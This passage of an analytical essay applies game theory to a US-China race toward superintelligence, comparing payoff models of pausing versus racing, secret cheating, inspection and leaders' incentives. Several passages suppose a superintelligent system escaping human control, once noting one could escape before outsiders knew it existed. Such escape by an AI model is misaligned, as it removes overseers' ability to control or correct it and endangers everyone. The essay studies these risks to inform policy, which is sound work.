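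Habit may not be the whole explanation, because a moderate danger can make racing a reasonable precaution. In this game a state should pause only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is at least 1/r. At r = 3/2 that threshold is 67 percent, so a government that had no idea what its rival would do, and so put the chance of a pause at 50 percent, would race. The threshold falls to 50 percent at r = 2 and 10 percent at r = 10. Conitzer says most people at the meeting would have put r much higher than 3/2. If they are right, pausing is the natural default even for a state that doubts its rival will pause.

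The story also treats lighting a candle as a distinct act. Conitzer admits that developers may never face such a clear-cut moment, since AI already does part of the work of building its successors. He suggests that people could create one by agreeing on a red line.

### When the second project adds part of the damage

Conitzer expects the right model to lie somewhere between his two extremes, but he doesn't work out the cases in between. A small extension of his game, not in his article, covers them. Suppose the second project adds k times as much damage as the first, with k between 0 and 1. If both states race, each gets 1 − (1 + k)r. The other three payoffs stay the same.

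When the rival pauses, racing pays if r is below 1. When the rival races, joining in brings a gain of 1 and extra damage of kr, so it pays if kr is below 1. This gives three cases:

- If r is below 1, racing is dominant. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if r also exceeds 1/(1 + k), and otherwise a deadlock.
- If r exceeds 1 and kr is below 1, it is an assurance game.
- If kr exceeds 1, it is harmony.

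| Share added by the second project (k) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r below 1 | never | r above 1 | never |
| 1/4 | r below 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 4 | r above 4 |
| 1/2 | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| 1 | r below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | r above 1 |

The border stays at r = 1 whatever the value of k, because a state whose rival has paused is deciding about the only project in the world, so the danger a second would add doesn't matter. Once r is above 1, though, a higher k makes a joint pause easier to reach. The required confidence that the rival will pause is (1 − kr)/(r(1 − k)). At r = 3/2, it falls from 67 percent when k is 0 to 50 percent when k is 1/3, and to zero when k reaches 2/3. If each extra project makes the world noticeably more dangerous, a state has some reason to hold back even when it expects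 its rival to break the pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a state already in a race. In the extended game, this holds only when k is 0, because joining a race is worth 1 − kr. For any larger k, a bad enough disaster will make a state stop.

The share could also be larger than 1, if rivalry made both projects more careless than either would be alone. In that case, when r lies between 1/k and 1, each state wants to do the opposite of its rival, as in the game of chicken. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives an illustration in which the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do, so the second project adds twice as much danger as the first. Gan's game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each government values strategic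 control four times as much as survival without it, which makes a 50 percent chance of control worth the extra danger.

### How large is the share?

How the danger adds up depends partly on whether it comes from the technology or from the people who build it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the American and Chinese projects will fail for the same reason and k will be close to 0. If a method exists but careless developers might get it wrong, each project carries a separate risk of failure.

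Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. If the two chances are independent, the total is 19 percent, so the second project adds 9 points to the first 10 and k is 0.9. If the outcomes have a correlation of one half, the second project adds 4.5 points and k is 0.45. If the projects always fail or succeed together, the second adds nothing and k is 0. If the catastrophe is also 20 times as bad as a project is good, r is 2. The game is then harmony when the projects are independent and an assurance game in the other two cases. To pause in an assurance game, a state must be about 9 percent confident that the other will pause if the correlation is one half, and 50 percent confident if the projects always fail or succeed together.

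*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a developer combining safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and always fail together, using all ten leaves the risk at 10 percent. Correlation hurts that developer, because a disaster requires all ten techniques to fail, which would rarely happen if they failed independently. With rival projects, one failure is enough for a disaster, so correlation lowers the total danger. It also takes away a state's reason to pause alone. According to the paper, there was no known study devoted to which safety techniques share weaknesses, so there is little evidence from which to estimate k.

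In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that the safety of different developers' systems may be correlated even if the developers don't coordinate. But if safety takes a lot of caution, having more developers raises the risk that one of them fails, because some will tolerate more danger than others or care more about profit and power. On that view k is well above 0, and it may differ between the two states. A reckless government would add much more risk by joining a cautious one than a cautious government would by joining a reckless one.

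A second project adds danger only while it runs, so timing matters too. Gan simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind, using risk figures taken from a published scenario rather than estimated. In one version, the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field ends the danger from both projects, perhaps by intervening against the other. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A joint pause of 24 months, during which safety research continues, lowers it to 7 percent. In the other version, each project stays dangerous until it reaches that level itself, and the chance of catastrophe with the same pause is 79 percent. The value of a pause depends heavily on whether the winner can and will make the loser's project safe, which the first version assumes without explanation.

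*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion study of competing companies, shows that how companies respond to more competitors can depend on how their dangers are assumed to add up. If the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same as companies join, each company counts a smaller part of the danger it causes and races harder. The share of computing power that goes into more capable systems rises from 11 percent with two companies to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four. If each company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, companies may slow down as more of them join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

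### Four outcomes for unequal states

The one-round model by Roussel and colleagues has a leader and a laggard. It includes a danger that most arms-race models leave out, which *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls a public cost. A missile or nuclear warhead endangers its owner by inviting retaliation, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its builder directly. The essay therefore rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The project's scientists understood how the atomic bomb would work and could test it. But nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins, and a system that worked as designed might still pursue the wrong goals.

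A state in the model gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and not the value of winning that the same letter stood for in Papenhausen's formula. If control is lost, both states suffer a cost of C. The chance of that is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, which combines things such as computing power, research progress and GDP, and on uncertainty, σ. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

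1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, though, one of the states always wins, so σ acts more like luck.

They name four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Trust.** Mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable, as in an assurance game.
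- **Safe Harmony.** Both states find it best to pause.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.

Which outcome occurs depends on two thresholds for each state. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It pauses against a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))ℓ − 1

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)ℓ − 1.

If W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 5.2ℓ − 1 and 19.7ℓ − 1. At parity ℓ is one half, which puts them at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 only mutual racing is stable, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 mutual pause is also stable, which makes it an assurance game. Above 8.9 only mutual pause is stable, and the game is harmony.

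With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader will pause against a pausing laggard at any C, and against a racing laggard if C is above about 1.4. The laggard will pause against a pausing leader only if C is above about 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows the payoffs when C = 2, with the leader's payoff first.

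| Gap of 0.2, C = 2 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The laggard has little to lose by taking risks. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which is enough for the laggard to accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it has more reason to make sure it wins safely.

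A gap between the states can help or hinder a joint pause. At C = 3, two equal states could sustain a pause, but if one were 0.2 behind, it would break it. At C = 5, equal states might still race out of mistrust, but with the same gap mutual pause is the only equilibrium, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a modest lead is the worst position for a pause, although they associate mutual racing with near-parity, where they think the temptation to cut corners is greatest. With a gap of about 0.13, mutual racing is the only equilibrium for every C up to about 3.1, almost twice the limit at parity. The laggard still has a good enough chance of winning to want to race, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races.

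More uncertainty makes a pause easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing against a pausing rival multiplies the odds of winning by only 2.1 instead of 4.5, and the thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9 when W = 0.7 and σ = 0.1. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium need not be against a state's interest, but they do not predict one. They see current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

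### Can a state pause and still win?

The thresholds are low largely because of how the model defines a pause. If both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each at parity. A leader 0.2 ahead that pauses while the laggard races still has a 62 percent chance of winning. A pause in this model is closer to the careful development in the RAND study than to a halt.

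The results change if a paused state cannot win. Suppose a joint pause is worth 0 to both states and a state that races alone is sure to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so a joint pause becomes stable only when C reaches about 5.7, whatever the gap. A state that pauses alone is sure to lose and faces the same danger as before, so racing remains the best reply to racing however large C is. Safe Harmony and Subversion both disappear. Roussel and colleagues, like Papenhausen, count only the winner's project as dangerous, so a second project adds no danger. In their model, pausing alone can make the world safer only because the cautious state might win.

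Their assumption is more reasonable for a short pause by a leader. In Gan's simulation, the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If the leader pauses for those 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent even though the follower races throughout, compared with 27 percent if both pause and 80 percent if neither does. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a 12-month pause without an agreement, but if it pauses for longer, the follower will overtake it.

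A leader can also slow down in a way that raises the total risk. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when the model leaves out the follower, but raises the total chance from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is racing. The ceiling delays the leader mostly in the late stages, when systems are most dangerous, and this lets the follower catch up with a dangerous system of its own. These numbers depend on the scenario's very high risks, but they show that a model that counts only the winner's project can miss the risk the follower adds.

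The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is another input that affects the results. In the formulas the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a riskier race is automatically a faster one. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds at parity are:

| Risk of catastrophe if the winner raced | Mutual pause is stable from C of | Mutual racing stops being stable at C of |
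|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to keep, but it also makes a race harder to leave. At a 30 percent risk, a state that stops alone improves its rival's odds twentyfold. Danger and speed need not rise together like this. If developers took large risks through incompetence and gained no time, a higher risk would make both thresholds easier to reach.

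### Should the laggard stop first?

In these models the laggard is usually harder to persuade than the leader. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two AI companies and think it might apply to the United States and China. In their model, danger depends only on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond what safety research can handle. The other company adds no danger until it catches up, so in the equilibrium with restraint it races while the leader may wait for it. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to stop. There is some evidence that people behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

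A contributor to an online forum has argued the opposite, that the laggard should pause first, because a laggard with no chance of winning gains nothing by pressing the leader. If it visibly stops, the leader, which expects to win anyway, can slow down too and take more care. The laggard still loses the race, but it is more likely to survive.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas support this in a limited range. With a gap of 0.2 again but C = 1, both states race if neither can commit to pausing, and the laggard's payoff is about −0.05. If the laggard could bind itself to pause, the leader would get 0.88 by pausing and only 0.68 by racing, so it would pause too, and the laggard would get 0.12. But when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whether or not the laggard does, so the laggard would give up an advantage by pausing and get nothing in return.

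Even at C = 1 the promise is hard to keep, because the laggard could get 0.26 by racing once the leader had paused. So the leader must be able to see that the laggard has stopped, and to retake the lead if it starts again. The laggard must also prefer its rival's victory to a catastrophe. A government that regarded foreign domination as no better than extinction, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, would have no reason to make that victory safer. Coming second must also be worth little, since a laggard that could still get useful systems of its own would lose them by pausing. The forum contributor later abandoned most of the argument, partly because they no longer thought a short pause would be nearly enough to solve the problem of control.

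China does not meet the condition that the laggard has no chance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Nobody has converted this lag in months into the units Roussel and colleagues use for the capability gap. But a government that thinks it might still catch up has a reason to race that a hopeless laggard lacks, and its rival is less able to pause alone.

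## Models in which the race unfolds over time

A state that misjudges its rival in a one-round model cannot correct the mistake. Real governments would choose repeatedly, and each could respond to what the other had done.

### Why repetition helps

Suppose two states play a prisoner's dilemma once a year. Each gets 2 if both pause (R), 3 if it races alone (T), 1 if both race (P) and 0 if it pauses alone (S). After each year, the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing for another. Each state could follow a strategy called *grim trigger*, in which it pauses until its rival races and then races forever.

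With an 80 percent chance of another year, the game lasts five years on average. If both states follow grim trigger, each expects 2 a year, or 10 in all. A state that breaks the pause at the start gets 3 in the first year and then 1 a year for an expected four more, or 7 in all, so neither state breaks it. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to keep both states in the pause whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent.

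This is a case of the *folk theorem*. As Abraham and colleagues explain, players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, cooperation breaks down, starting with the last round. Both race in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will race then whatever happens earlier, neither can deter the other from racing in the round before, and so on back to the first.

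Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the repeated game, because a state whose rival will race every year should race every year too. The table compares two long-run plans, with the American payoff first.

| Expected total over all years | China follows grim trigger | China always races |
|---|---|---|
| **US follows grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **US always races** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

With these payoffs, the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an assurance game, and a state should start by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 25 percent likely to do the same.

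### If the winner ends the game

An opponent of a pause objects on an online forum that superintelligence would end the game. Whoever built it first could stay ahead permanently, so nobody would be left to carry out the threat. A country that uses a nuclear weapon reveals itself within minutes and can expect retaliation, but a country could cross the decisive threshold in AI secretly. Each state would foresee that the other will be tempted to finish building superintelligence at some point, so neither would cooperate now.

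Part of this objection is wrong, because the folk theorem doesn't require any chance that the game never ends. The game in the example is certain to end eventually, but grim trigger still works because each year there is a good chance that the game will continue for another.

More seriously, a state could end this game by winning it. Suppose a state that breaks the pause might reach superintelligence before its rival can respond, and that victory is worth 34. If it succeeds, it gets 34 in addition to the first year's 3. If it fails, both states race from then on, which is worth 4. With a 10 percent chance of success, breaking the pause is worth 3 + 0.1 × 34 + 0.9 × 4 = 10, the same as keeping it. With any higher chance, breaking the pause is worth more, and grim trigger no longer deters it.

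The threat is unnecessary in an assurance game. Suppose the danger of losing control cuts the expected value of victory from 34 to 6. Breaking the pause is then worth only 9, even if success is certain and no one can respond. One of the forum's readers similarly argued that the state that broke the pause also loses if AI systems end up in control, and that waiting is worthwhile if people learn to manage the danger in the meantime. The writer acknowledged having assigned winning a positive value, but thought the danger made inspection harder, since nobody could tell whether a paused rival was using its computers for safety research or to break out of the pause.

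That would give a state more reason to doubt its rival. The writer also claims that a state with no idea of the odds should race, because racing minimises its greatest possible regret, but this depends on the payoffs. With Papenhausen's values of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster, a state that paused could regret at most 2, if its rival won a race that it could have won itself. A state that raced could regret 9, if its rival had paused and its own project then escaped control. On those values, a state that wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret should pause.

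### When any round might be the last

Abraham and colleagues include the final move in their repeated model. As in their one-round game, two countries choose between developing AGI carefully and racing. In each round, there is a probability n that AGI doesn't arrive and they play again. If it arrives, the game ends with the one-round payoffs: A for coming first, B for coming second, and a loss of c to both if either raced. Until then, ordinary AI progress earns each country C per round if both are careful and M if both race, while a country that races alone gets F.

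In the simpler version, each country sticks to one approach until AGI arrives. Mutual care is stable if

((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where x is again the chance that a careful country beats a racing one. The square bracket contains the net gain from racing in the one-round game. With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, it is 0.6, so the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns at least 0.07 more per round than racing alone. Such a small difference is enough because the countries collect interim returns nine times on average before AGI arrives.

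Returns earned during the race can also undermine restraint. At c = 2 the one-round game is an assurance game, but if racing alone earns an extra 0.05 per round, mutual care is no longer stable. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate these returns. Careful development might earn more if customers pay for reliability, but a company that releases better models sooner would usually expect speed to earn more.

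The other version lets the countries use grim trigger. Mutual care then holds if

c + (n/(1 − n))(C − M) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(F − M).

If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, this reduces to c > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, c must exceed 1.6 in the one-round game but only 0.16 when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving per round. The threshold is lower because a cheater improves its chance of coming first only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats. After that, both countries race, neither has an advantage, and both face the danger.

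So deterrence can still work in a game with a final move, depending on how likely the present move is to be the final one. If the chance of AGI arriving this round rises to 50 percent, c has to exceed 0.8, so restraint gets harder as AGI comes closer. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed, although they note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. They also assume that racing doesn't change it, so racing affects who wins but not when. A round also has to be long enough for a country to notice cheating and respond. If a secret project could get from its first forbidden step to AGI within that time, the forum writer's objection would apply in full.

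### A race against safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment. They think the results might also apply to states. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026.

Each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has built. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may increase with the distance above the threshold. After a pause, a system above the threshold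 stays dangerous until the threshold catches up. *Pacing* means staying level with the threshold.

As an illustration, suppose racing makes a firm's profit grow by 40 percent a year and its rival's shrink by 20 percent. The threshold rises at half the speed of racing, so pacing has half these effects. Firms discount future profit at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold. The table gives a firm's value, in multiples of its current yearly profit, if both firms had to commit for ever to racing or pacing.

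| Outcome for a firm | Profit growth | Hazard of 5% a year | 15% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace (R) | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| It races alone (T) | 30% | 20.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Both race (P) | 20% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| It paces alone (S) | 0% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

If both firms pace, profit starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent a year. At a discount rate of 30 percent, each firm is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. The hazard acts like a higher discount rate. When commitments are lifelong, the game is a deadlock at a hazard of 5 percent, a prisoner's dilemma at 15 percent and an assurance game at 25 percent.

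Fudenberg and Koh's firms make no such commitments. They see each other's progress and can respond at once, which makes restraint easier to sustain:

- **Only racing.** At 5 percent, both firms are better off in a race than pacing together, so there is no joint restraint to protect.
- **Racing and pacing.** At 15 percent, both are equilibria. A firm that speeds up never gets the 6.7 for racing alone, because its rival matches it immediately. It gets 4 instead of 5, so it prefers to pace. But if its rival is going to race anyway, it prefers to race too.
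- **Only pacing.** At 25 percent, racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is slightly ahead and level with the threshold can slow down, and nobody is in danger until its rival catches up. That safe interval is worth more than the lead.

The borders between these regions are at hazards of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth a firm gets from its own racing and β is the growth it loses from its rival's racing. In the example, the borders are at 10 and 20 percent. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as under the rising hazard.

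In the middle region, a leader benefits from slowing down only if its rival slows down too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that waits for its rival and then has to race anyway ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. When the pacing strategy is an equilibrium, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. A change in the firms' expectations may be enough to move them from one outcome to the other.

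Firms can also start too far above the threshold to pause. Even under the pacing strategy, they race for ever if safety research would take too long to catch up, because they would give up growth during a pause while the danger continued. In the illustration, two equal firms would wait at most about one year if the hazard is 15 percent and about two years if it is 25 percent. An agreement to pause may therefore be easier to reach before systems become dangerous than after.

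Faster safety progress favours restraint, mainly because a firm gives up less growth by pacing. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of racing speed, the borders would fall to 5 and 10 percent, and a hazard of 15 percent would be enough to make pacing the only equilibrium. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the fastest development, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because the race then takes a long time to become very dangerous.

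Patience helps if the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse dangers later. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't move the borders. Patience matters for a different reason in the earlier grim trigger example, where a player has to care about future punishment.

When the model is applied to governments, its largest gap may be that nobody ever wins the race. A lead brings more profit, but the rival survives and can always respond. The firms also count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else, as a government might.

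### When greater danger does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize if it keeps control. If it loses control, both states suffer the same disaster. The paper finds a "suicide region" in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

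Suppose the first state to deploy has an 80 percent chance of keeping control, deployment costs it 10, and a disaster costs each state 50. If the prize is worth 20, going first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 − 10 = −4. Coming second is worth −10, since the second state gets no prize and faces the same 20 percent chance of disaster. So the state deploys. It prefers going first to coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, although going first has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 25.

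If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 50, both states would lose another 10 in expectation, whichever went first. The lower bound of the suicide region would stay at 12.5, but the upper bound would rise from 25 to 37.5. Greater danger therefore widens the region without discouraging deployment. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can avoid the war by holding fire, so a worse war makes attacking less attractive. It also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would not stop the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. A warning shot might even speed up the race if each state trusted its own precautions more than its rival's. In the example, a state that put its rival's chance of keeping control at only 60 percent would go first for any prize above zero.

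The paper bases its calculation on each state's choice between going first and coming second, and leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. It includes a formula in which more research time makes AGI safer, but it compares the two payoffs at a single moment, with the same chance of disaster in both.

Adding that case changes the result. Suppose each state gets 0 if neither deploys, and each is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy.

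| Outcome for a state | Prize 20, disaster 50 | Prize 30, disaster 50 | Prize 30, disaster 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys alone (T) | −4 | 4 | −6 |
| Both try to deploy (P) | −7 | −3 | −13 |
| Only its rival deploys (S) | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If a disaster costs 50, a prize of 20 is inside the suicide region and the states are in an assurance game, but a prize of 30 is outside it and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the cost of a disaster to 100 brings the prize of 30 inside the region and makes the game an assurance game. The widening of the suicide region therefore matches Papenhausen's finding that greater danger makes a joint pause stable. Greater danger also makes a pause easier to reach. With a prize of 20, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back falls from 43 percent when a disaster costs 50 to 18 percent when it costs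 100.

The paper explains that it leaves out joint restraint because it describes a race already under way, in which each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Abraham and colleagues instead describe states that have yet to decide. In the RAND model too, a state that is sure its rival will deploy should deploy, however large the danger. The two models therefore differ more on whether a state that is already racing can come to believe that its rival will stop than on the danger. The paper dismisses voluntary pause agreements because they leave the payoffs unchanged, which is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance games above.

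The paper says that reliable monitoring could reduce the pressure to race for a time, because a state that knew its rival was far from being able to deploy could wait until deployment was worth the risk. Near the end, though, monitoring could set off a rush, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. The paper proposes sharing the prize, since neither state would gain by going first if each were sure of half.

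Fudenberg and Koh's model also allows a leader to make everyone safer by slowing down, for as long as its rival is still behind. In the suicide-region model, one state's restraint achieves nothing because its rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. The first assumption better fits a state with a clear lead, and the second better fits two states that are level at the last step. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond to each other indefinitely, while the suicide-region model treats the first deployment as final. If deployment is final, greater danger still favours joint restraint, as the table shows, but a state can no longer count on protecting itself by responding to its rival.

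### How long can cheating stay secret?

Developers have more capable systems internally than they release. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that races in secret builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

In the illustration with a hazard of 15 percent, a state gets 5 from pacing. A cheater gets 4 if its rival notices at once and 6.7 if its rival never notices, so cheating is better only if the rival takes more than about three years to notice. Pacing can tolerate longer secrecy when the hazard is greater. The break-even lag is about one year at 12 percent and about seven years at 18 percent. Below 10 percent pacing fails whatever the lag, and from 20 percent upwards it can survive any lag.

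These lags are long because, in the model, a lead only makes profits grow faster. If a lead of months could be decisive, the tolerable lag would be much shorter. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a system brings neither profit nor danger until its owner deploys it. But a government could use a powerful system in secret, and the system could escape control before anyone outside knew it existed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could make restraint easier by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, work inside them.

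*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which stopping is irreversible, so a firm cannot threaten to start again. The danger comes only from development and ends when both firms have stopped. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of capability, because a firm at that level knows its rival will follow if it stops. Reasoning back from the end therefore supports restraint in this model instead of undermining it. But if firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

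In that model, faster detection can either help or hinder a pause. It shortens the time a firm waits for its rival to follow, so the firm loses less by stopping first. But a firm also loses less by racing on until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms do that, neither stops. When each suspects that the other may never stop, progressively faster detection can first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately and then restore it.

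Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* deals most directly with cheating between states. In its example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does, both race and the cheater gets 1. A 32 percent chance that the rival responds in time lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, which makes it no better than pausing. But a rival's attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which may be more risk than a government is willing to take.

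The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause. Both states go on acquiring computing power, so a secret project that starts later advances faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, but only 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster, and after 18.9 months inspection costs more than the states gain from the pause. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last at least until month 31.8 of a planned 36. At the original cost, it could last 25.5 months if both states also committed to the same safety research and verified it. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and the agreement would never be worth signing at the original cost of inspection.

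These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes the leader. But the leader resumes development on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

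When a race would be very dangerous, a pause agreement that relies on punishment can be weaker, because a state that catches its rival cheating may still prefer to keep pausing. Gan finds this using the risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would not carry out its threat to resume development, so inspection cannot deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only until month 10.4.

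## Leaders, companies, further states and the option of sabotage

The tables so far treat each country as a single player with one set of payoffs and two moves. In practice, a few officials decide, companies build most of the systems, other countries may join in, and a state that fears its rival's project can attack it. Some of these complications make racing more tempting than it is in the tables, while others leave the payoffs in the same order but make a rival harder to trust.

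### What a leader has to gain

Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and put survival first. A reader of their paper replied on an online forum that this switches between the interests of populations and those of states. Both populations may be best off if both countries pause, the reader argued, but a state, as an actor in its own right, would still rather be the only one racing.

The same gap can exist between citizens and their leader. Suppose the citizens have Papenhausen's payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster. Their leader has the same payoffs for losing and disaster but values winning at 4, because it would also bring secure office, a place in history and perhaps a much longer life. The table gives both sets of payoffs when the probability of disaster is 20 percent.

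| Outcome | Citizens | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Their country races alone (T) | −1 | 1.4 |
| Both race (P) | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Their country pauses alone (S) | −2.6 | −2.6 |

The citizens are in an assurance game, with a crossover probability of 10 percent, while the leader is in a prisoner's dilemma, with a crossover probability of 31 percent. One such leader is enough to prevent a pause.

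A leader's private interests can also favour a pause. A leader who already holds great power has less to gain from winning. Katzke and Futerman fear that a successful project would let the few people in command of it seize the state. If they are right, a president or party secretary who doesn't trust those people has more to lose from success than most citizens do.

Roussel and colleagues describe "nested games", in which the party in power in the United States is also playing to win the next election, on a four-year cycle, and may choose policies that go against the country's long-term interest. If superintelligence is ten years away, neither the victory nor the disaster will happen before the next election, so growth and investment in the meantime count for more, which usually favours racing. But voters can also reward caution. In 2023 polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 61 percent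 of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and about 60 percent supported a six-month pause. A government that expected to lose votes by breaking a popular agreement would have a lower T than the table gives it, although the polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

### Races inside a country

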